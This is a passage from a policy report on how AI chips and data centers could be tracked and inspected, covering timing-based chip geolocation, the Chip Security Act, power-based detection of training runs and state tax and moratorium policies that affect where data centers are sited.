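Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the compute in the export-end allegations. Employees of the server maker Supermicro allegedly diverted about 80,000 chips through a front company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. It is unclear how many of the other 50,000 or so, if any, went to China.

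### Registers, inspections and satellite positioning

A chip register lists each chip's serial number, owner and declared location, and owners update it when they sell or move a chip. An overseer can detect a false entry only by comparing it with other evidence. Customs records allow a crude comparison. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap suggests large-scale smuggling but doesn't identify the chips or the sellers.

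Inspectors can check a register by visiting a site and reading serial numbers. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed shows that such a check can reveal a huge shortfall, but only after the chips are gone.

Satellite positioning works badly for installed chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals have trouble reaching hardware inside a data center. An owner could also feed the receiver fake signals. Tracking devices are more useful during shipping. American authorities have hidden them in selected chip shipments, according to a Reuters story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

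### Timing a reply

The most promising method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Advanced AI chips already contain unique cryptographic identifiers, so they can prove their identity over a network. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using them with "landmark servers", trusted computers at known places. A check takes four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number.
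2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. Other servers repeat the test, and the chip must be somewhere within range of all of them.

Each server converts its measurement into a distance:

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

If a signal takes 2 milliseconds to reach a chip and return, it has at most 1 millisecond to travel each way. Light travels 200 kilometers per millisecond in fiber, so the chip is within about 200 kilometers of the sender if the signal travels in fiber all the way. Microwaves travel through air at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometers per millisecond, so the absolute limit is 300 kilometers. An owner can delay replies to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer.

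The table shows the fastest possible replies to a server in Singapore.

| Location of chip | Distance from Singapore | At the speed of light | Through straight fiber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | about 20 km | 0.13 ms | 0.2 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | about 310 km | 2.1 ms | 3.1 ms |
| Sanya, southern China | about 2,000 km | 13 ms | 20 ms |
| Beijing | about 4,500 km | 30 ms | 45 ms |

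A reply within 2 milliseconds rules out mainland China by a wide margin and Kuala Lumpur by a narrow one, but it can't show whether the chip is in Singapore or Johor. The strait between them is about a kilometer wide, and light in fiber crosses it in 5 microseconds. Cable detours, network equipment and the time the chip takes to sign its reply can all add far more delay than that. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the method, puts its accuracy at about 50 miles, and a circle of that radius around Johor Bahru includes all of Singapore.

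This confusion does little harm to controls on China, since Malaysia and Singapore are both far from China and now need the same licenses. Borders with China are more of a problem. In Nvidia's test between Chicago and Ashburn, signals took about twice as long as they would have in straight fiber, where light travels a third slower than in a vacuum. With similar detours, a chip 100 kilometers from a server would take 2 milliseconds to reply, and the server could only establish that the chip was within 300 kilometers.

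As a rough rule, then, the chip can be no more than a third as far from the server as the border is. Hanoi is about 130 kilometers from China, so a server there could rule out China only for chips within about 40 kilometers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also notes that users near such borders need unusually high accuracy, and suggests adding other network-based checks.

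The test locates a chip's secret key rather than the chip itself. Someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key and put it in a cheap device in Malaysia, which would then respond to the test in place of a chip in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their hardware characteristics instead. Their prototype recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

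A smuggler can also simply disconnect the chip. The overseer would then see that a chip in Johor had stopped responding, but not that it was now in Shenzhen. Chips in transit or in storage don't respond either. Timing therefore works best with a register of which chips should be online, and it needs someone to investigate those that don't respond.

### CSET's comparison of the methods

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the options in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026). They considered five categories:

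- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, timing, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to

Of the methods assessed, only physical inspections and timing were judged verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. All the others fell short on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. An owner can stage what a video shows, for example.

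The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. In every scenario, timing detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. CSET concludes that the best approach would probably be a timing system with a small number of physical inspections. The study recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

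The cost result is plausible because most of the work in timing is automatic. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had earlier estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The 10 million scenarios show that the ranking doesn't depend on a particular set of costs. But they are all variations on one model, so they can't show whether that model is right about how smugglers would respond.

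Feldgoise acknowledges that timing has serious limitations and doesn't expect any method to stop smuggling completely. Location checks would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, but Feldgoise thinks it's impossible to know how many smugglers this would deter.

### How siting changes cost and accuracy

Dispersing chips makes inspections much more expensive but has little effect on the cost of timing-based location checks. An inspector can check 100,000 chips at a single site in one trip, but would need 100 trips if the owner spread them over 100 sites. A few servers can run timing checks on every site in a region, so the cost of those checks depends more on the number of regions with chips than on the number of buildings.

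Location checks become less accurate as the distance between the chips and the servers grows. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would put the servers in or near major data center hubs, but developers increasingly build where they can get power. By the three-to-one rule, a server 500 kilometers from a site can place its chips only within 1,500 kilometers. That is good enough in central Australia but not in northern Thailand, which is close to China. The overseer could put a server at the site, but would then have to stop the owner from moving it or tampering with it.

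Large sites are harder to fake because a smuggler supplying one would have to falsify the locations of many thousands of chips, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* points out. But small losses are easier to hide at a large site. If 1 percent of 100,000 chips were normally broken or switched off, 1,000 chips that stopped responding would attract no attention. If they were H100s, they would exceed the 758-chip threshold for the new license for data centers with Chinese customers. Checking for such losses is a good use of CSET's small number of inspections, because an inspector can ask to see the broken chips.

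### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version that allows a year.

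The Chip Security Act would allow timed replies as a way to check a chip's location, but would not require them. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists them alongside on-site audits, certifications by American companies that keep control of their chips, and other mechanisms that the Commerce Secretary may accept. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the March 2026 text calls for "periodic" audits when it should require audits at random or at very short notice. The objection is sound because an owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive.

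On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the bill to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to agree. Congress still has to pass the package, though it has passed a defense bill every year for more than 50 years. If the one-year limit survives, the requirement could start as late as December 2027. In the March text, the requirement applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover chips that are already abroad and stay where they are.

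Nvidia can monitor some of those chips sooner. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that monitors chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, which can track chips for American government audits. A cloud company that refuses could presumably lose access to new chips. But CSET found that inventory management tools generally weren't secure enough, and Nvidia has declined to say whether its software could prevent smuggling.

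### Objections to tracking

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately said the opposite. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview with Foster, notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's later decision to impose Fleet Intelligence on customers makes Foster's account more believable. Transformer also describes a demonstration of the timing method on Nvidia's H100.

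Critics also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that adding location features to chips could give attackers a way into the systems that use them, including those of American allies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the software would only confirm a chip's approximate region and couldn't see its models, data or computations. That is how the software is meant to work, but the critics are worried about bugs. Some risk would remain, though it seems manageable if the new code is small and outsiders can examine it.

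The privacy objection is weaker, because data center operators already record each chip's temperature and power consumption, which can reveal more about their business than a location accurate to 50 miles.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that foreign buyers may lose trust in American chips and choose other suppliers. For now they have few alternatives, since Huawei produces far less compute than Nvidia. This objection to location checks will become stronger if Chinese chips catch up.

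### The right location with an unknown user

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) therefore treats a chip's location, user and use as three separate things to verify.

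Chinese companies get a lot of compute without moving any chips to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Location checks could help find the smuggled chips. To find the ones used remotely, an overseer needs the cloud companies' customer records and some way to check what the hardware is doing. Megaspeed rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and any that stayed at their declared sites in Malaysia would have passed a timing test.

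## Inspecting sites and verifying what their hardware does

Inspectors need access to a data center's building, hardware, records or staff to learn exactly how many chips it holds, whether the chips are training models or serving them, who the customer is, and whether other sites are working on the same job. Satellite images and location checks don't show any of this.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four claims that an inspectorate would have to check:

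- The declared jobs ran as the operator described them.
- The models and data in those jobs comply with the rules.
- The known data centers did no other large jobs.
- Nobody has a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection of chips.

A cheater will go for whichever claim is hardest to check, so the whole system is only about as strong as its weakest part.

Dispersion hampers the search for hidden sites more than the monitoring of known ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and examined which measures would stop working as the compute needed for a violation fell. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Monitoring known sites should remain feasible, though more expensive, because inspectors would cover every chip there anyway. Yet the eight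 proposals focus more on known sites.

### Counting chips and watching the doors

The simplest check is to visit the site and look for a random sample of the serial numbers its owner has reported. Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could start doing this within a year if they wanted to. Ansari, who rated the readiness of 20 hardware-related mechanisms in April 2026, considers physical inspection usable now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

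Cameras and joint checks at the gates could cover the time between visits, as they have under nuclear treaties. Inspectors could also come during construction to check for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear plants. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, because that would make monitoring and inspection much harder.

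Counting chips takes about the same total effort whether the owner keeps them at one site or spreads them across many. Suppose inspectors want a 95 percent chance of noticing that 250 chips are missing from a site. They have to check about 1,200 serial numbers at a site with 100,000 chips, but only about 60 at a site with 5,000. Checking 20 of the smaller sites therefore also takes about 1,200 serial numbers. However, the travel, cameras and gate checks required increase with the number of sites.

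### Telling training from inference

Inspectors could read the code running on the chips, but that code is among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a time, with limited contact with their home country.

A power meter reveals much less, but it can detect the swings in demand that ordinary training causes about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, it caught at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator had declared as inference, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter needs only two readings a second and can sit on the site's power input, outside the operator's control.

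They then tried eight ways to hide a run. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector, hiding training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87 percent of these runs. In small-scale training, varying the work this way also took roughly two to four times as much compute to produce an equally good model.

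Low-communication training between sites shouldn't remove the power signal, because the chips within each site still work in sync. However, the simulated operator didn't have the batteries and other equipment that companies such as Microsoft use to smooth out power swings. The detector searched for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it would need a wider range to catch the 4.8-second steps in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design. Other workloads with a similar rhythm also trigger the detector.

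Tests on real hardware are at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) compares an operator's declarations with the current a GPU draws, using measurements from an Nvidia H200 NVL rather than a working data center. Kimpson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rahman and Tajdari, who used the chips' own sensors to identify training with 98.2 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest workloads when they were disguised.

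Governments could instead make large training runs impractical on some chips. Scher and Thiergart propose grouping chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. A pod could still serve a text model, but the connections between pods would be too slow for ordinary large-scale training. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and the method needs no new chips.

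Low-communication training weakens this idea. Ansari describes a proposal to limit traffic outside a pod to 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) per second, but Google has already trained a small model over slower links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Cheating would still take much more compute, because Google's test used only a few groups of chips, while 100,000 chips would form about 780 pods. If each eightfold increase in the number of groups wastes a third of the compute, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, a run on 780 pods would need almost four times the usual computation.

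### Checking what the operator declares

A power meter can't show which model a company trained or on what data, so an inspectorate needs records of both and some way to test them.

One way to verify a training run is to repeat part of it. The developer keeps saved copies of the model from different points in the run, along with the data and settings. The inspectorate picks a few segments at random, reruns them on a separate cluster and compares the results. Both sides have to trust that the cluster is secure against leaks and faked results, and no such cluster exists yet. Scher and Thiergart estimated that the method would take one to five years to get ready.

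The inspectorate then subtracts the verified work from everything the chips could have done. The remainder must be too small for a violation, so the measurements have to be very precise. If 5 percent of the capacity of 100,000 H100s went unexplained for a year, it could supply about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30 percent of peak speed, just under California's threshold. If the chips were split evenly among 20 sites, the gap at each site would equal only 250 chips, so someone has to add the gaps together.

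Network taps record samples of the data passing between servers so that inspectors can compare them with the declared jobs. Baker and colleagues point out that capturing all the traffic between chips would require redesigning the hardware next to them, and that taps are useless on encrypted data unless the operator shares the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a cluster's traffic for later checks, but the design is still schematic and doesn't address undeclared clusters.

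In principle, chips could provide the best records. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software. That software could log which code and data the chip used and sign the log with a secret key, so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. This scheme is weak against an owner who has physical access to the chip. Baker and colleagues recall that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. If existing chips prove too insecure, they might have to be replaced, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

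People can also reveal violations. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology, and many people usually know about a large project. Google's paper on Gemini, for example, lists 1,254 contributors. Spreading a run over more sites adds technicians and guards, though they may not know what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the number of people a project needs, leaving fewer who might talk.

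The table combines ratings from these papers. The time estimates are Scher and Thiergart's, from November 2024.

| Check | What it can show | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits and chip counts | how many chips are there, and of what type | usable now |
| Gate checks | whether chips enter or leave | under two years |
| Power meter on the site | whether one big training run dominates | works in simulation |
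| Rerunning samples | whether a declared job took place | one to five years |
| Network taps | whether traffic fits the declared jobs | design stage |
| Signed records from chips | what each chip ran | needs research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | potentially any violation | usable now, reliability unclear |

The checks that are ready mostly establish what hardware a site has. Those that could establish what the hardware did are mostly unfinished.

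### One site or twenty

Scher and Thiergart imagine a forbidden training run that needs 100,000 H100s. A government could put the chips in one data center or divide them among 20, each with 5,000 chips and about 6 megawatts of power. They argue that if splitting the run made it 30 percent more expensive, a state determined to cheat could easily afford the increase.

An inspectorate that covers 20 sites instead of one pays its per-site fixed costs 20 times. If it keeps five people at every site, it needs 100 people instead of five. It also has to install and maintain 20 sets of cameras and gate checks.

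But the cheater now has 20 places where something can go wrong. If the inspectorate chooses sites independently of each other:

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − chance of a visit × chance that a visit reveals the run)^(number of sites)

Suppose each site has an independent 10 percent chance of being inspected during a training run, and one visit is enough to reveal the run. A run at a single large site then has a 10 percent chance of discovery. If the run is spread across 20 sites, the chance is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

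This result depends heavily on its assumptions. The table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption about the 20 sites | Chance of discovery |
| --- | --- |
| Each has a 10% chance of a visit, and any visit reveals the run | 88% |
| Half of the sites are unknown to the inspectorate | 65% |
| A visit reveals the run only a quarter of the time | 40% |
| The inspectorate makes no more visits than it would for one site | about 10% |
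| Inspectors visit either all of the sites or none | 10% |
| All of the sites are unknown | 0% |

The rise to 88 percent comes entirely from extra inspections. A 10 percent chance of a visit at each of 20 sites means two visits on average, compared with 0.1 for a single site. An inspectorate whose budget doesn't grow with the number of sites gains nothing from having more of them.

Visits to the 20 sites may also be correlated, because all of the sites could be in a country that suddenly refuses entry or belong to an owner whom the inspectorate has no reason to suspect.

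Inspectors' rights determine what a visit can reveal. If they may only count chips, they will only confirm that the 5,000 chips are where the owner said they were. If they can read the job logs or examine the model, they have a fair chance of noticing that the model is much too large for the site, or that updates keep arriving from elsewhere. Spreading the run across small sites helps the cheater only if a visit to one of them reveals the run less than about 5 percent of the time, assuming that a visit to a single large site always would.

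Hidden sites are the biggest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. All 20 sites would be under that limit, while the single site would be far above it. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory onward, so that the inspectorate knows about each site before choosing which to visit.

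### Shared cloud sites

A cloud data center may have hundreds of customers, and the operator can move their jobs between machines, so inspectors can't tell who is using the chips by counting them. Power metering is also less useful at these sites. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the main job had 90 percent of the AI equipment's peak power, whereas a customer training on a tenth of a site's chips would be much harder to detect among the other customers' jobs.

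The cloud company's billing records can fill some of this gap, but inspectors who read them will also see the business of customers unrelated to the investigation. Asking only about large customers would reduce this exposure, but it would allow compute structuring.

It can be hard to tell whether a cloud company or its customer is to blame for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, because they are likely to notice them sooner than a foreign inspectorate would. Failure to report would then suggest that they were complicit. That seems fair when one company hosts a whole training run, but a company that hosted only a twentieth of the run could easily have missed the violation.

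### Models that run in many places

Inference is harder to inspect across sites than training. Copies of a finished model don't need to exchange data, so a company could run 1,000 copies in 1,000 buildings. A rule about how people may use the model has to cover every copy, and power measurements can miss small deployments because the power they use falls within the margin of error.

Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights of private models in a few highly secure, closely monitored data centers. This is a strong reason to concentrate inference, but it conflicts with the commercial reasons for placing it near users. The approach also can't work for models whose weights are published, since anyone with suitable chips can run them.

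According to *Beyond Training*, 15 of 20 proposed mechanisms for overseeing inference build on technology that major providers already use. None of the 20 would be adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself, so they are better suited to regulating cooperative companies than to verifying a treaty between rivals.

### Who can stop a run

A government can cut the power to a single site. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort that makes monitoring known sites dependable, because it can turn off every chip in the building from one point if inspectors can't resolve their doubts. The method needs no new technology, but it also shuts down anything else that runs there, which is a problem at shared sites.

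When one company trains a model across several sites, its own government can order it to stop, but a government that controls only some of the sites has less power. Losing one site halts a synchronous run until the operator restarts it without that site, while in low-communication training the other sites can continue. If five of 20 equal sites were in one country and its government closed them, the rest of the run would take a third longer. The developer would still have saved copies of the partly trained model and could resume wherever it found more chips.

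Cloud companies can stop a run on rented chips by suspending the customer's accounts, which they already do for other reasons. But they would have to act together, and the customer could move to a provider in another country. If the run is decentralized, there may be no company that can stop it.

An off-switch built into each chip would work regardless of the building, the operator or the country. Under one scheme Ansari describes, each chip needs a license that an authority renews periodically, and the chip's performance drops to 1 percent of normal when the license expires. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, plus four more years for them to become widespread. The political obstacle may be bigger, because few countries will want chips that a foreign government can turn off. Requiring several governments to agree before the switch is used would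 make it more acceptable, but also slower and easier to block.

### Whether oversight on this scale is practical

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, sees AI as ordinary "distributed computing". On this view, anyone who wanted to govern AI in general would need power over every networked computer in the world, which is unrealistic. Ansari considers this the strongest skeptical position in the literature and accepts that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

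Ansari argues that inspection doesn't have to be perfect. The IAEA, for example, tries only to ensure that cheating leaves evidence. Similarly, a state might be able to tamper with a few chips in a laboratory, but tampering with thousands would be too expensive. Baker and colleagues also limit their scheme to jobs that use thousands of advanced chips for months, which excludes nearly all of the world's computers.

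Rough numbers support the reply, at least for known sites. The 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 would fill 3,200 sites of 5,000 each. Visiting a tenth of those sites each year would mean 320 inspections, which an international agency could manage. Keeping five inspectors at every site would take 16,000 people, so permanent monitoring is realistic only if the chips are in far fewer places or the automatic checks start to work. Koopmanschap and Barten count only one of the eight proposals as moving chips into monitored facilities, although Scher and Thiergart also suggest it.

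The reply is weaker for unregistered chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that attribute 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100 equivalents to particular companies and another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. If a tenth of those were in the wrong hands, they would be enough for three training runs of 100,000 H100 equivalents each.

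Algorithmic progress also supports the skeptics' case. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. A model that takes 100,000 H100s today would then take about 3,700 in three years, fewer than one of the 20 small sites holds. A cheater would no longer need to link sites, and the inspectorate would have to treat every building of that size as a possible violation by itself. Baker and colleagues accept that no inspection scheme can keep a given capability out of reach forever. They see its purpose as overseeing the most advanced models long enough for governments to prepare defenses before others catch up.

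## Using tax breaks, permits and public land to influence location

AI clusters would be easier to inspect if governments could steer them toward fewer, larger sites. American governments already influence where data centers go, mostly for reasons unrelated to inspection. States compete for the investment, while many towns want to keep them out.

### The tools and who controls them

State sales tax would normally apply when a data center buys servers, but most states exempt these purchases, often on condition that the company invests a minimum amount or creates a minimum number of jobs. In *State Taxation of Data Centers*, a Tax Foundation paper, Walczak estimates that without an exemption, a $1 billion data center would owe $58.3 million in sales tax in the first year and $9.7 million in each later year, at the average American rate of 7.52 percent.

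Counties and cities can also reduce their property tax for a particular project, or agree on a fixed yearly payment instead. States use their tax breaks to attract a company to the state, and local governments use theirs to attract it to a particular county.

| Tool | Who usually controls it | How it can affect location |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales-tax exemption | state legislature | makes servers and building materials cheaper |
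| Property-tax agreement | county or city | lowers the yearly tax on buildings and equipment |
| Zoning and permits | local and state governments | can block a site or limit its size |
| Grid-connection rules | utilities and their regulators | determine when a site gets power and who pays for upgrades |
| Lease of federal land | federal agencies | makes a site available on the agency's terms |

Walczak argues that taxes are the easiest tool for state lawmakers to use, since they can't change the climate or quickly make electricity cheaper. But tax breaks may still have little influence on where developers build. Newkirk and colleagues' hypothetical training site, with 100,000 H100s, would cost about $3.8 billion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt. A full sales-tax exemption would save its owner about $220 million in the first year. Newkirk and colleagues value a year of the site's lost compute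 at $2.1 billion, so the exemption would offset five to six weeks of delay. Even if delay costs half as much as they assume, a developer should prefer a taxed site to an exempt one if the taxed site gets power three months sooner.

### How much of Georgia's growth came from its tax exemption

Georgia has exempted data center equipment from sales tax since 2018. In *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, a University of Georgia study for the state's audit department, Justice and Shepherd (2025) estimate that the exemption accounts for 30 percent of data center activity in the state. The other 70 percent would probably have occurred anyway. A 2022 study had assumed that the exemption was responsible for 90 percent.

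Justice and Shepherd modeled data center employment with a fixed-effects regression, which removes the influence of traits that stay the same over time, such as a state's geography. They also controlled for electricity prices, the supply of workers, and wages in data processing. They estimated employment from the floor area of data centers across the country and the number of workers per thousand square feet in Georgia's tax applications.

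The 30 percent figure is better than the old one, but it's still rough. Justice and Shepherd give no margin of error, so it is unclear whether 15 or 50 percent would fit the data almost as well. Fixed effects also can't remove the influence of things that changed while the exemption was in force, such as the growing number of construction workers and suppliers in Atlanta with data center experience. Floor area is a poor guide to compute, because a hall full of AI servers has far more computing power than an older hall of the same size.

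The 2022 researchers had no usage data from Georgia, so they borrowed the 90 percent figure from a 2019 study of Virginia. The drop from 90 to 30 percent therefore doesn't mean that the exemption lost two-thirds of its effect. Justice and Shepherd do expect exemptions to become less effective as more states offer them, and between 37 and 42 states now have some kind of data center incentive.

Tian and colleagues, by contrast, found that state tax incentives had become more important over time. Both results could be right, because once nearly every state has an exemption, a state without one may lose many projects even though offering one wins few. Companies usually consider tax breaks last, after narrowing the list of sites by disaster risk, infrastructure and electricity. A tax break can then decide between two good sites. In 2009, when Apple seemed to be leaning toward Virginia for a data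 center, North Carolina passed an incentive worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple built there instead.

Georgia's exemption is expensive for what it achieves. If only 30 percent of the activity depends on it, the state grants more than $3 in tax relief for every dollar that goes to a project the exemption attracted. Justice and Shepherd estimate a net loss to the state budget of $433 million in 2025, growing to $780 million in 2030.

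Those loss figures are probably too high, because they count the whole exemption as lost revenue. Georgia would have collected no sales tax from the 30 percent of projects that would not have come without the exemption. Leaving them out reduces the 2025 loss to about $290 million. That is still a lot to pay for influence over less than a third of the industry. The estimate also doesn't show whether those projects would otherwise have gone to another state or not been built at all.

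### Washington and Virginia change their tax breaks

Washington State still offers a tax exemption for equipment in new data centers, according to Plautz (2026) in *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives*. A 2026 bill ended the exemption for replacement servers and for data centers that qualify through refurbishment, according to the Washington House Committee on Finance's *House Bill Report ESSB 6231* (2026). Supporters expected the bill to raise about $200 million this year. The governor signed it on April 1, 2026, and it took effect on July 1, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Washington Removes Tax Exemption for Data Center Equipment Replacement* (2026).

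Washington therefore now taxes new chips in an old building but not in a new one. AI companies are especially exposed to the tax because they often replace servers after about three years, compared with five or six for ordinary cloud companies. The tax could in principle increase the number of sites, but at 6.5 percent plus the local rate it won't persuade a company to abandon a working building, because a new one would cost far more. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, the data centers cost 60 percent as much as the servers inside them. The law is more likely to affect companies that are expanding anyway and can choose which state gets the newest chips. Opponents warned the committee that activity would move to other states, though they didn't estimate how much.

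Politicians in Virginia, the largest data center market, argued for months about ending the state's tax exemption for data centers. The state Senate wanted to abolish it and raise around $1.6 billion, according to the Miami Herald, but the House and Governor Abigail Spanberger were reluctant to end existing agreements with companies. The compromise, which Spanberger signed on June 30, keeps the exemption and adds a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity data centers use. Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026) explains that the state will refund anything it collects above $600 million a year. Revenue would reach that limit if data centers used an average of about 6.2 gigawatts.

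A data center that drew a full gigawatt all year would owe $96 million. That probably won't deter a developer who is in a hurry, because it is less than 5 percent of what a year's delay would cost at a site that size, based on Newkirk and colleagues' figures.

The tax may be more useful as a source of information. It also applies to qualifying electricity that a data center generates for itself, so Virginia will need figures for on-site power that doesn't appear in utility records.

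### Moratoriums and local votes

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide moratorium on large data centers, which will last up to a year while the state writes rules to protect the environment and the grid (ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026)). According to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), the threshold is 50 megawatts, and the governor's wider package would include a review of developers' tax incentives and a requirement that they contribute to grid upgrades.

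Some New York legislators want to go further than the state's data center moratorium. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that a bill with strict rules for data centers was on its way to Governor Hochul in early December.

Maine nearly became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers. In April its legislature voted to block data centers above 20 megawatts until November 2027, by 79 to 62 in the House and 21 to 13 in the Senate, according to JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. She supported a temporary moratorium but wanted an exemption for a project at a former mill in the town of Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. Mills signed a separate bill that bars data centers from business incentives,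 as Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* reports.

Most restrictions in force are local. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected a review requirement. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*, counts five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums among the measures that passed. Voters also defeated 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centers. Limits had won all six local votes earlier in the year, and three more votes were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

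Measures reach the ballot mainly where a project or organized opposition already exists, so these votes don't represent national opinion. But developers want to build in those same places. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes and has seven of the sites in Epoch AI's database, including Meta's Prometheus. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) names electricity costs and local control as voters' main concerns. Neither has much to do with what the chips compute, so a promise of better AI oversight is unlikely to persuade these voters.

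### What happens to refused projects

Opponents of moratoriums often say that projects will just move to the next state. Industry groups said this in Maine but gave no data. The November votes and New York's moratorium, which is less than five months old, are too recent to show whether this happens.

The projects that refusals stop are hard to count. At the end of 2025, Georgia had 63 active data centers, 35 under construction and 249 more announced. Justice and Shepherd warn that many announcements are expressions of interest rather than firm commitments. The same caution applies to New York, where projects totaling more than 12 gigawatts, not all of them data centers, were seeking grid connections when the moratorium began. If a town rejects a proposal that the developer would have dropped anyway, the vote doesn't change where compute ends up.

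The best evidence on taxes suggests that they shift some data centers between U.S. states. Among states with many data centers, only California broadly charges them sales tax, and Walczak observes that California companies put far more of their data centers in other states than a need for backup sites would explain. However, California also has expensive land and electricity, so taxes can't be the whole explanation.

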